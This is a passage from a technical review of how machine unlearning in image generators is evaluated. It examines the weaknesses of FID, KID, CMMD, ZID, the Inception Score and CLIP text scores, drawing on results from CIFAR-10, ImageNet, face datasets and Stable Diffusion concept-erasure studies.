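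Varshney and Torra (2025), in *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention*, reject noise as the target, arguing that a retain-only model would still complete forget photographs from general patterns. Their method raises the training error on the forget photographs for a few rounds and then trains on the retain photographs again. They keep FID and IS, but in an experiment small enough to allow retraining, they compute FID against the retain-only model's outputs, so lower is better on the forget set too. With one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a collection of very small photographs) as the forget set, their method has a forget FID of 16.2, compared with 123.6 for Li and colleagues' method. IS lies between 1.05 and 1.13 for every method on both sets, too close to its minimum to be useful.

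Varshney and Torra also tested classes they describe as unseen, which the six-column table leaves out. They used FID to measure how far each unlearned diffusion model's completions moved from the original model's. For the method of Li and colleagues, with the larger hole, the FID was 13.8 on the retain classes and 79.1 on 50 unseen ones. The contrast is only suggestive, because the paper names different photograph collections for the two tests and comes from a competitor. If it holds up, most of the damage doesn't show up in the retain columns because the training protected exactly the classes they cover.

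The more recent *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses none of the three scores. It steers a generator with auxiliary models while it produces a picture, leaving the weights unchanged. In the experiment, the generator produces pictures of a requested ImageNet class rather than completing images. Half of the dog classes are randomly assigned to the forget set and the other half to the retain set, so the retain set includes close relatives of the forgotten classes. Because a naive method could output noise for the forget classes, the paper measures content and quality separately. For content it uses VQAScore, in which a vision-language model judges whether a picture matches a text description. At a modest setting, the average score on the forget classes fell from 97 to 20 per cent. For quality, another model compares pairs of pictures from before and after unlearning. These comparisons showed little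 loss on the retained dogs and some on the forgotten ones.

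## Visual noise that beats photographs: what FID misses

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) produced 512 images that look like visual noise but have a better FID than real photographs. Chen started with 64-by-64 images of random pixels and used gradient descent to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception feature vectors close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The procedure did not require recognisable objects, and none appeared. Against the reference set, the noise has an FID of 24.7, while 512 held-out ImageNet photographs have an FID of 58.6. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs 76.0.

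In the six-column tables, a low retain FID counts as evidence that a generator still makes the right pictures, and Chen's noise would pass that test. The noise is an extreme case, but FID also fails in more ordinary ways that affect the retain and forget columns unequally.

### Same mean, same covariance, different pictures

Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero, and one dimension is enough to show how little this guarantees. Take a number that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0, and its variance is 1 because its square is always 1. A standard bell curve also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance between the two is

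(0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0

The two distributions still share no probability mass. One consists of two isolated points, and the other has zero probability of producing either exactly.

Chen proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution at Fréchet distance zero from it. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance works. If it is Gaussian, one can build the other distribution from independent random +1s and −1s, stretched and rotated to give the right covariance.

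Collecting more images does not help FID distinguish real features from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. Chen constructed a two-cluster set of feature vectors that matched real CIFAR-10 features in this way. With 2,000 vectors in each set, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for a second set of real features. With 25,000 vectors, the values were 2.00 and 1.99.

The noise images scored better than the held-back photographs because Chen fitted them to the same 512 photographs used to calculate FID. They could match even the chance features of that sample, which differed from those of the held-back photographs. An unlearning method is unlikely to produce such images unless it trains on FID directly. For example, the static in Li and colleagues' experiments raised forget FID sharply.

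Milder versions of the problem are more plausible. Chen distorted real feature vectors in four ways, by small and large amounts, and restored the mean and covariance each time. FID was higher for the severely distorted set than for the mildly distorted one in only 45 to 55 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than guessing. Unlearning could therefore damage a generator in this way without changing its retain FID.

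On the forget set, the same fault means a low FID does not prove that the material has survived. Li and colleagues wanted to match the mean and covariance of the forget photographs' pixels. If a method matched those of the Inception features instead, its outputs could be unrecognisable noise with a forget FID near zero. This result would count as a complete failure to forget, because the upward arrow in the table means that higher is better. A high forget FID does show that the mean or covariance of the features has changed, but not what the pictures now depict.

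### Fewer images, higher FID

The held-back photographs have an FID of 58.6 even though they come from the same collection as the reference set. Nearly all of that score is due to the small number of images. Two samples from one source never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and because FID is a squared distance, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues derive the expected size of this error for one-dimensional bell curves. For two samples of m numbers from the same standard bell curve, the expected error is about 3/m, with 2/m from the difference between the sample means and about 1/m from the difference between the sample standard deviations. With 100 numbers in each sample, the average measured distance is therefore about 0.03, although the true distance is zero. FID works in 2,048 dimensions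 instead of one, so its error is far larger. In Chen's real-against-real comparison, FID was 24.3 at 2,000 images and 1.99 at 25,000, although the true distance was zero in both cases.

The effect is just as visible with generated images. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, tested StyleGAN2, a GAN, on FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs. The same trained generator had an FID of 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. The FID also depended on which copy of Inception-v3 was used. With 50,000 images, it was 5.30 using the original TensorFlow version and 3.69 using the one supplied with PyTorch.

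Li and colleagues' tables contain an apparent example. In their main test, which uses 5,000 photographs per set, the VQ-GAN has a retain FID of 15.0 and a forget FID of 83.4 after unlearning. In their comparison of different values of α, which uses 500 photographs per set, the same method with the same α (0.25) and hole size has a retain FID of 92.7 and a forget FID of 183.4. Someone who saw only the smaller test might conclude that unlearning had badly damaged the generator.

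But the number of images is probably not the whole explanation. The VQ-GAN's retain CLIP similarity also differs, at 0.74 in the main test and 0.65 in the smaller one, and an average of cosines does not systematically rise or fall with the number of images. The MAE's retain FID is almost twice as high, and so worse, in the smaller test (115.9 against 59.9), but its CLIP similarity is better there (0.80 against 0.72). Something else must differ between the tests, perhaps the choice of photographs.

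This bias should also affect image completion less than ordinary generation. If an evaluator compares the completions with the photographs they came from, a perfect completion has an FID of zero at any sample size, because the two sets are identical. The bias then affects only the part of the picture that the generator gets wrong. Even a perfect generator that works from random numbers or prompts would score above zero on a finite sample.

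The bias is most misleading for paired scores when the two sets differ in size. Suppose an evaluator tests a face generator on 50,000 retain images and 5,000 forget images before any unlearning. Based on the figures from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, its retain FID would be about 5 and its forget FID about 12 if the two sets were equally hard. A reader might mistake this gap for forgetting, but measuring the original model on the same two sets would reveal the error. Computing retain FID on fewer images after unlearning than before would also falsely indicate damage to the model.

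Using the same number of images everywhere removes most of the problem but not all of it, since the bias also depends on the distributions. Bińkowski and colleagues built two artificial sources of 2,048-dimensional vectors and compared each with the same target. The true distances were 1123.0 and 1114.8, so the second source was closer. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1133.7 and 1136.2, and all 100 repetitions wrongly ranked the first source as closer. The estimates barely varied, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was correct every time. Bińkowski and colleagues also prove that no estimator of FID is unbiased for all distributions.

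The bias can also make a loss of variety look harmless. When Chen shrank the spread of real features by a tenth, with 2,500 images in each set, FID fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43. In a test with 200 images and features reduced to 128 dimensions, FID correctly ranked a severe loss of variety as worse than a mild one in only 27 per cent of cases. With 5,000 images, FID did much better, rising from 6.0 to 57.9 as Chen made StyleGAN2's faces more alike. A small retain test is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned generator has kept its variety.

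### Seat belts, bow ties and the classes of ImageNet

The feature vectors cause a separate problem that more images cannot fix. Inception-v3 calculates its ImageNet class scores from these vectors in one simple step, and its training did not reward keeping information that does not help tell those classes apart.

ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated face picture affected FID most and found that they were mostly outside the face. They tended to coincide with whatever ImageNet object the network predicted, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

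To find out how much this matters, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues changed which of StyleGAN2's pictures they counted, without changing the generator. They used Inception-v3 to find the most likely class for each of 50,000 real face photographs, then selected generated faces to match the number in each class. For example, both sets had the same number of images classified as bow ties. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70, or by 11 per cent. The same Fréchet distance computed on CLIP features fell from 2.76 to 2.74, or by less than 1 per cent. With features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it fell by 8.5 per cent.

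In a stronger version of the test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues gave each of 250,000 generated faces a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 faces according to them. FID fell to 1.78, about a third of its original value, but the faces looked much the same as before, and the Fréchet distance computed on CLIP features fell by only 4 per cent.

Another comparison is evidence that the CLIP distance is not simply insensitive. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a second face generator with the help of an ImageNet classifier and compared it with StyleGAN2 at a point where the two had similar FIDs. The second generator's faces were visibly more distorted, in line with an earlier study of human preferences, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly better CLIP distance. The researchers still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and for spotting outright failures. Their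 warning is about comparing generators with different designs or training procedures, as a table of unlearning methods does.

How much this matters for unlearning depends on the kind of images involved. Li and colleagues tested the unlearning of ImageNet classes in VQ-GAN and MAE. Inception-v3 learned the features that distinguish those classes, so FID should detect their disappearance well. Forgetting a person's face is much harder to measure, because FID responds more to clothing and background than to the face. After unlearning, a face generator could distort the faces it should retain with little change in FID. It could also raise FID by drawing fewer bow ties, even if every face stayed intact. On the forget side, FID could rise because the background has changed, even though the person is still perfectly recognisable.

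### Better pictures, worse FID

FID also depends on the reference photographs, and better pictures sometimes get a worse score as a result. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They gave it captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps improved the pictures' ImageReward, a score from a network trained to predict human preferences, but worsened their FID against the COCO photographs.

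To find the cause, Lee and Kim treated FID as the transport distance between two Gaussians and split it into parts. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance that a point moves is the sum of the squared distances along perpendicular directions. One can therefore choose 2,048 perpendicular directions in feature space, compute how much of the movement lies along each, and add the results to get FID again. In symbols, if T(x) is the point to which x moves and w is a direction of length 1, the share of that direction is

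FD(w) = average over x of ( w · (x − T(x)) )²

With 50 steps, FID was 14.6. The top direction accounted for 24 per cent of it, and the next for less than 4 per cent. The top direction also accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps grew.

Lee and Kim then looked for a concept that described the top direction. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best matched prompts about a single clean subject and those that best matched prompts about a cluttered scene. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave them a direction for simple composition. Of the 24 concepts they tested this way, simple composition best described the top direction. With more steps, the generator's pictures moved further towards simple compositions. People may well prefer such pictures, but they are less like COCO photographs, which tend to be cluttered.

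The direction that carries two thirds of the rise only partly matches the simple-composition direction it is named after. The two have a cosine of 0.67, and the simple-composition direction alone carries 39 per cent of the rise. The two thirds are also a share of the net change. About 440 directions together account for 162 per cent of the rise, and small decreases along the others bring the total back to 100. Composition therefore explains much of the rise, but not all of it.

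Other reference sets give different results. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) tested the same range of steps with six collections. ImageReward generally improved with more steps on all of them. FID improved on two collections of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but worsened on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. It stayed nearly flat on MJHQ-30K, a set of pictures chosen for their looks.

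Lee and Pak attribute the differences to the geometry of each reference set. They measure how tightly its feature vectors cluster and how many directions they spread across. In their statistical model, clustering accounts for 71 per cent of the variation between collections in FID's response to extra steps, and spread accounts for 66 per cent.

Six collections are very few for such a model, and COCO does not fit the pattern well. It is slightly more concentrated than MJHQ-30K by both measures, so its FID should have behaved a little better, but it behaved worse. The two studies are also not independent, since they share an author, a generator and a range of steps. The dependence on the reference set is well supported within this set-up, but the geometric explanation is more tentative.

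Lee and Pak also compared FID with precision, which is high when the generated pictures resemble real ones, and recall, which is high when they cover the variety of the real ones. FID followed precision much more closely than recall on the face collections, but it followed recall more closely on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K.

This matters most on the retain side, because a retain set usually has to be broad. A retain FID measured against COCO may rise if unlearning makes pictures a little cleaner and simpler, which would be a false alarm. The retain FID may also hardly move when unlearning makes individual pictures worse but keeps the set varied, so the damage could be missed.

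It also undermines the pairing of retain and forget scores. Treating a low FID as good on the retain set and a high FID as good on the forget set assumes that the score responds to a given change in the same way on both. But a forget set may be a single class or a single face, while the retain set covers dozens of classes. Given Lee and Pak's evidence, FID may then mainly track picture quality on one set and variety on the other. A forget FID that is twice as high for a narrow set as for a broad one also doesn't show that the generator has forgotten the narrow set twice as well.

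### What KID, CMMD and ZID repair

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a replacement for FID. It uses the same Inception features but compares them in pairs. The similarity of two feature vectors x and y with d features each is

k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

KID is the average similarity between two different real images, plus the average between two different generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are equal apart from chance, so KID is zero on average at any sample size and can come out slightly negative. Bińkowski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's training and test photographs and found a KID of practically zero with 2,000 images, whereas FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

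KID thus removes the upward bias but not the random error. With 100 images and 100 features, Chen found that a KID-based test detected shrinkages of 5 to 25 per cent in the features' spread less than a quarter of the time. When there are only a few dozen photographs to forget, KID may be too imprecise to support any conclusion.

It does little about the other faults. With a single feature, multiplying out the cube shows that KID equals

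3 × (difference in means)² + 3 × (difference in average squares)² + (difference in average cubes)²

The ±1 variable and the bell curve have the same mean (0), average square (1) and average cube (0), so KID is zero as well. KID also failed to detect Chen's noise images, which scored −0.00005 against 0.000009 for the real photographs. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose faces to minimise FID, KID fell by 88 per cent even though they were not trying to lower it. Lee and Pak found that KID depends on the reference set much as FID does.

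Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD in 2024. Unlike FID, it takes its feature vectors from CLIP and compares them with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that decreases smoothly with the distance between two vectors. This kernel can in principle distinguish any two distributions. With k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), for example, the squared distance between the ±1 variable and the bell curve is about 0.044 instead of zero.

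The dependence on ImageNet comes mainly from the Inception features rather than the Fréchet distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel on Inception features, and their chosen faces lowered that score by 88 per cent too, while the Fréchet distance on CLIP features hardly changed. CMMD, which uses CLIP features, should therefore be much harder to mislead with bow ties. Its dependence on the reference set is an open question. Lee and Pak found that this dependence remained with features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, but they did not test CLIP features.

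Chen proposes ZID (*Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic*), which pools the real and generated feature vectors and adds up the similarities within each group, using three measures of similarity. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to see what totals chance alone would produce. If both groups are more similar internally than chance predicts, they probably lie in different places. If one group is unusually similar internally and the other unusually dissimilar, the first is more tightly packed. Making these two comparisons with each of the three measures gives six numbers, which ZID combines into a single score.

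The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for the held-back photographs, and none of 499 shuffles scored as high as 17.2. Unlike FID, ZID can also indicate whether the generated pictures vary too little or too much, but it could not do so for the noise because two of the similarity measures disagreed.

ZID scores for unlearned models can be compared only between tests that use the same number of images, the same features and the same reference set. The accompanying significance test is too strict for a retain set. It detected a difference from real photographs at every setting Chen tried for BigGAN and a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, so it would probably reject the original model as well as the unlearned one.

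FID even outperformed ZID at detecting missing classes, the focus of many unlearning experiments. With 200 images in each set, FID detected the absence of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 85 per cent for ZID. When half the classes were missing from a 200-class set, the figures were 94 and 80 per cent.

| Fault of FID | KID | CMMD | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged | Partly cured: also compares third powers, but missed the noise | Cured in principle | Largely cured: detected the noise |
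| Rises when there are fewer images | Cured, though random error remains | Cured with the same kind of estimator as KID | Test allows for sample size, but scores need equal numbers of images |
| Depends on ImageNet classes | Not cured | Largely cured by CLIP features | Not cured with Inception features |
| Depends on the reference set | Not cured | Untested | Untested |

None of the three would show what has replaced the forgotten material. Lee and Kim's decomposition comes closer because it can label part of a distance. Applied to a forget set, it could show whether a high FID comes mainly from the direction of the forgotten concept or from something unrelated, such as blur or a change of background. They have used it on images, videos and proteins, but not yet on unlearning.

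## One set of photographs, three Inception Scores

In 2018, Barratt and Sharma computed the Inception Score of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with three versions of the Inception network and got 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9. The three networks classify ImageNet about equally well, with accuracies of 75.6, 77.2 and 77.7 per cent.

The highest and lowest scores differ by 1.5, which is more than the whole spread in some comparisons of unlearning methods. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) proposes a way to make a diffusion model draw one class in place of another and tests it by removing airplanes from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Its table gives Inception Scores for three unlearning methods, all between 9.41 and 9.78. The range is still only 1.44 when the retain-only model, which scored 8.34, is included.

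Papers normally use the same classifier for every method in a table, so the ranking within a table may still be sound. Comparing scores from different papers is riskier, and no conversion factor would correct for the change of classifier, because the network that gave CIFAR-10 its highest score gave ImageNet's validation photographs their lowest (63.0, against 63.7 and 65.9). Those three ImageNet scores are close, though, given standard deviations of about 8. Barratt and Sharma attribute the differences in scores to small differences in the networks' weights, but that may not fully explain them, since the networks came from three software libraries and one had an older design.

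Ma, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PECKER*, propose a faster version of Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD). They compare it with some of the same rivals on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another collection with ten classes. Several of their Inception Scores are far from the earlier ones:

| Collection and model | *Score Forgetting Distillation* | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retain-only model | 8.34 | 1.58 |
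| CIFAR-10, SFD | 9.51 | 9.03 |
| STL-10, retain-only model | 8.30 | 1.73 |
| STL-10, SalUn | 10.89 | 16.02 |
| STL-10, SFD | 10.93 | 10.76 |

The two very low scores come with FIDs of 303 and 274, so they are very unlikely to be for the retain-only model's ordinary pictures. They may be for pictures it generated when asked for the class left out of its training. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scores 47 per cent higher on STL-10 in the later paper. The reason isn't obvious, but possible causes include the classifier and differences in retraining.

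Some researchers replace the classifier altogether. *iADD* (2026) computes its "Inception Score" with CLIP. It turns each image's CLIP vector into a list of probabilities, so the "classes" are the vector's coordinates and need not represent kinds of objects. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) scores two diffusion models with different copies of Inception, but takes care to compare methods only within each model.

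### Splitting the sample

Barratt and Sharma also show that the score depends on the number of groups, usually ten, into which an evaluator divides the images. With the PyTorch network, the score was 9.91 for all 50,000 images together and 9.81 on average for 20 groups of 2,500. (Their main comparison gives 9.74 for ten groups, which is lower than the figure for 20, so something else must have differed as well.)

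The score falls because the calculation estimates p(y), the overall mix of classes, separately for each group. If a generator draws cats and dogs equally often and the classifier always recognises them, the true score is 2. With two images per group, half the groups contain one of each animal and score 2, and half contain two of the same animal and score 1, so the average is 1.5. With one image per group, the score is always 1, because p(y) is then identical to p(y|x).

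Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, work out the size of this error. The average uncertainty per image, H(y|x), is an ordinary average and has no bias. The entropy of the mix, H(y), comes out too low because chance makes the mix in a sample more uneven than the true one. For K equally common classes that the generator picks at random and the classifier always recognises, their result implies that ln IS is too low by about

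(K − 1) / (2N)

where N is the number of images. With 100 classes and 5,000 images the score would be about 99 instead of 100. With 500 images it would be about 90.

Like FID's bias, this one looks like forgetting on a small forget set and like damage on a small retain set. Requesting the same number of images from every class avoids most of the problem with the Inception Score, but only if each group also contains every class equally. If the images are sorted by class and split into consecutive slices, a perfect ten-class generator can score 1 in every group. The algorithm in *iADD* takes consecutive slices, whereas the widely available implementation in TorchMetrics' *Inception Score* splits the images randomly, into ten groups by default.

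Barratt and Sharma recommend computing p(y) once from all the images and leaving out the exponential, so that the number of groups no longer matters, but the score still depends on the total number of images, N. Chong and Forsyth also show that the bias depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for two models does not make the comparison fair. To correct for this, they compute the score at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/N and extend the line to 1/N = 0.

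They also measured random error for BigGAN, a GAN that draws a requested class, and found that repeated scores from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of 0.12. An average over ten such groups would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.05. In Ma and colleagues' table, their own method scores 8.97 and SFD scores 9.03, and chance alone could easily produce that difference of 0.06.

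### Faces, bedrooms and other things outside ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is an awkward test for an ImageNet classifier to begin with. Barratt and Sharma measured the average uncertainty per image, H(y|x), in bits, where complete uncertainty over 1,000 classes is about 10:

| Images | Average uncertainty | Equivalent number of equally likely classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 |
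| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.66 bits | 25 |
| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 |

By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to random pixels than to ImageNet photographs. This is partly because ImageNet has many breeds of cat and dog where CIFAR-10 has one class for each animal, so the network splits its probability among the breeds. The ten classes it predicts most often for CIFAR-10 include "milk can", "threshing machine" and "sorrel". Barratt and Sharma take "sorrel" for the garden herb, but in ImageNet it means a reddish-brown horse, so that prediction is reasonable.

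The uncertainty also varies between classes. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) reports an average uncertainty of 2.14 for real CIFAR-10 trucks and 3.80 for real birds, apparently in natural-logarithm units. If unlearning replaced birds with trucks, the classifier would become more confident on average, even if the pictures were no better.

Bińkowski and colleagues trained eight GANs on bedroom pictures and got Inception Scores from 2.40 to 3.46, all above the real test photographs' 2.36. The GAN with the highest Inception Score had an FID of 122, and the one with the best FID (32) had an Inception Score of 2.80. On celebrity faces, the real photographs scored highest, at 3.76, but among the three generators the one with the best FID had the lowest Inception Score. If a forget set consisted of bedrooms, a fall from 3.4 to 2.4 would count as forgetting, even though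 the generator might have become better at generating bedrooms.

Paintings raise a similar difficulty, though these studies did not test them. ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals, so ships in two painters' styles may well get the same label. The score could then stay much the same when a style disappears.

Barratt and Sharma recommend replacing the ImageNet network with a classifier trained on the same kind of picture as the generator. Li and colleagues did this for scenes. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) does it for handwritten digits but keeps the ImageNet network for photographs of house numbers, where it reports low scores because ImageNet has few digits. However, a matched classifier can miss a lack of variety within a class. If a generator draws only one kind of truck, a ten-class network still gives every truck the same label,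 whereas an ImageNet network may detect that other kinds are missing.

### Swapping every forgotten class for another

Even with a perfect classifier, the Inception Score could not show what has been removed, because its formula does not include the class the user requested. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017) point out in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative* that the formula also ignores the mix of classes in the training data. An earlier variant, the Mode Score, was supposed to include that mix, but they prove that it cancels out, which makes the Mode Score equal to the Inception Score.

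Suppose the forget set consists of four CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, bird, deer and truck), with equal numbers of each, and the classifier is as confident as in the earlier ten-class example (0.91 for the right class, 0.01 for each of the others). In the overall mix, each of the four classes then has a probability of 0.235 and each of the remaining six has 0.01. For any one picture, the KL divergence is

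0.91 × ln(0.91/0.235) + 3 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.235) ≈ 1.232 − 0.095 = 1.137

The six absent classes add nothing, since their probability is 0.01 in both lists. The score is exp(1.137), or about 3.1.

Suppose unlearning replaces airplanes with automobiles, birds with cats, deer with horses and trucks with ships, and the classifier is equally confident about the new images. Each 0.91 moves to a different place in its list, and each 0.235 in the overall mix moves with it. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the score is still 3.1. This holds for any number of classes if each forgotten class gets its own replacement.

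The score can also fall to its minimum while every picture shows a forgotten class:

| What the generator draws for the four forgotten classes | Inception Score | Share of pictures showing a forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| The four classes, as before | 3.1 | 100% |
| Four other classes, one for each | 3.1 | 0% |
| Airplanes for every request | 1.0 | 100% |
| Automobiles for every request | 1.0 | 0% |

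Knowing the score therefore does not help one guess the last column.

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* proposes the AM Score, which, unlike the Inception Score, compares the mix of classes in the generated images with the mix in the training data. It adds the average uncertainty per image to the KL divergence between the two mixes, and lower is better. With the four original classes as the reference, the one-for-one swap would raise the score from 0.50 to 3.34, so the change would be visible. But the score would also rise to 2.41 for the generator that draws only airplanes. Counting the pictures that show a forgotten class is simpler and more direct. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) uses a classifier to count them among 50,000 generated images, and pairs the count with retain FID instead of an Inception Score.

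Several current methods make such swaps. In *Score Forgetting Distillation*, requests for an airplane produce automobiles. Ma and colleagues substitute automobiles for CIFAR-10 and birds for STL-10. Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues found in *Unleashing Uncertainty* (2025) that SalUn also replaces the forgotten class with one fixed alternative. In their tests, a classifier recognised the forgotten class in at most 1.2 per cent of SalUn's pictures and was very confident about what they showed instead.

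### The ceiling, and forget sets with one class

*Poolformer* (2025) proves that the Inception Score cannot exceed the classifier's number of classes, but the test set usually sets a lower limit. If the test set has n classes and the classifier assigns each picture its correct class with certainty, the score cannot exceed n. A generator that draws all ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly would then score 10 on the full set and 9 on a retain set without airplanes. Someone comparing the two scores might mistake the missing class for a ten per cent loss of quality.

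This lower ceiling applies only when the classifier's classes match those in the test set. Real CIFAR-10 photographs can score 11.2 because the ImageNet network divides some of the ten classes further. Scores from different classifiers or test sets therefore have no common scale. A score of 9 is excellent for nine matched classes, unremarkable for CIFAR-10 under an ImageNet network, and poor for 365 well-recognised types of scene.

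With a matched classifier, the Inception Score of a single-class forget set has a ceiling of 1, which is also the minimum. The score is therefore 1 whether every picture is a perfect airplane before unlearning or a perfect automobile afterwards. Noise probably gives about the same result. Spartalis and colleagues trained a generator to output noise for whichever CIFAR-10 class they wanted it to forget. Their classifier seems to have labelled this noise as birds throughout, because unlearn accuracy was 100 per cent for nine of the classes and 0 per cent for birds. Unlearn accuracy can therefore mislead too, since it indicated complete failure for birds even though the generator no longer drew them. Spartalis and colleagues discovered this by looking at the pictures.

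### The case for keeping it

Salimans and colleagues introduced the score with evidence that it follows human judgement on CIFAR-10. People could tell their generator's pictures from real photographs 78.7 per cent of the time, but only 71.4 per cent of the time when shown just the top one per cent of pictures by Inception Score. Generators that had partly collapsed, and so produced little variety, had relatively low scores. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* confirms part of this with a simulation in which the score generally rises with the number of classes that a generator still draws. Bińkowski and colleagues also found that the score responded to damaged photographs more consistently than Heusel and colleagues had reported.

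On a retain set with many ImageNet-like classes, a sharp drop in Inception Score is a useful warning that pictures may have turned into noise or that whole classes may have gone missing. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) similarly uses the score on ImageNet as a proxy for how many pictures are ambiguous mixtures of classes.

A high score is weaker evidence. Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide" and warned against optimising it directly. Barratt and Sharma optimised it by adjusting the pixels of GAN pictures until the network was almost certain of a chosen class, going through all 1,000 classes in turn. The pictures looked no more natural but scored about 900. The same procedure reached 986 when it started from random pixels.

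Recent unlearning papers mostly report the Inception Score as a measure of general quality or variety. *Score Forgetting Distillation* and Ma and colleagues use it this way for class removal and measure forgetting with unlearn accuracy, while *ReTrack* (2025) uses it as one of three quality scores when removing particular images. Even here, treating a higher score as better can conflict with the goal of matching the retain-only model. In *Score Forgetting Distillation*, that model has the lowest Inception Score of all the models with a reported score, on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, so the methods with the highest scores are the furthest in score from the model they are supposed to imitate.

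## Erasing objects and styles from Stable Diffusion: what CLIP shows

Papers on concept erasure often use the CLIP text score because it can include the name of the forgotten class, which the Inception Score's formula leaves out. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), for example, removes cartoon characters, painting styles and celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measures erasure by how low the CLIP text score falls on the erased concept, and retention by FID.

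A low CLIP score is good evidence of erasure only if more direct measures agree. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) scored the same edited generators with CLIP and with a classifier, and the two measures often disagreed.

### Seven methods, two measures

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Ten were objects, including a church, a garbage truck and a French horn, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They compared seven methods:

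- Gradient ascent trains the generator on pictures of the concept with the training loss reversed, so that it gets worse at drawing them.
- Task Vector trains a copy of the generator to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights the opposite way.
- ESD-u fine-tunes the denoising network so that the concept's name no longer steers the picture towards the concept.
- ESD-x does the same but changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture.
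- UCE also changes the cross-attention layers, but computes the new weights directly from a formula that swaps the concept for another text or an empty one.
- RECE repeats a calculation of this kind to remove other internal descriptions that would still produce the concept.
- STEREO finds prompts that still produce the concept and trains the generator against them.

The CLIP text score is the cosine similarity between each picture and a text such as "a picture of a garbage truck", multiplied by 100. It was computed with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Objects were also scored by how often a ResNet-50 classifier's first choice was the right class. Each edited generator drew ten pictures of each of the other 12 concepts to test retention.

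| Method | Erased concept: CLIP ↓ | Erased concept: recognised ↓ | Unrelated concepts: CLIP ↑ | Unrelated concepts: recognised ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 78.0% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 0.6% | 28.8 | 52.2% |
| Task Vector | 23.1 | 2.2% | 29.4 | 60.4% |
| UCE | 22.4 | 4.4% | 31.2 | 75.0% |
| RECE | 21.2 | 4.0% | 30.5 | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 21.1 | 3.6% | 30.8 | 71.3% |
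| ESD-u | 20.9 | 1.0% | 30.7 | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 0.0% | 29.0 | 52.8% |

The original model's figures come from another test in the same paper, so small differences from them mean little.

On the erased concepts, gradient ascent has the worst CLIP text score of the seven methods, but the classifier recognises the concept in only 0.6 per cent of its pictures, the second-best result. UCE has a better CLIP text score, but the classifier recognises the concept in its pictures about seven times as often. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.25, where 1 would mean that both put the methods in the same order.

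On the unrelated concepts, the two measures put the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the CLIP text score makes the differences look small. From the best method to the worst, it drops from 31.2 to 28.8, while the share of recognised pictures drops from 75 to 52 per cent. Someone who read only the CLIP column could easily miss that gradient ascent and STEREO had ruined many pictures of things they were supposed to leave alone.

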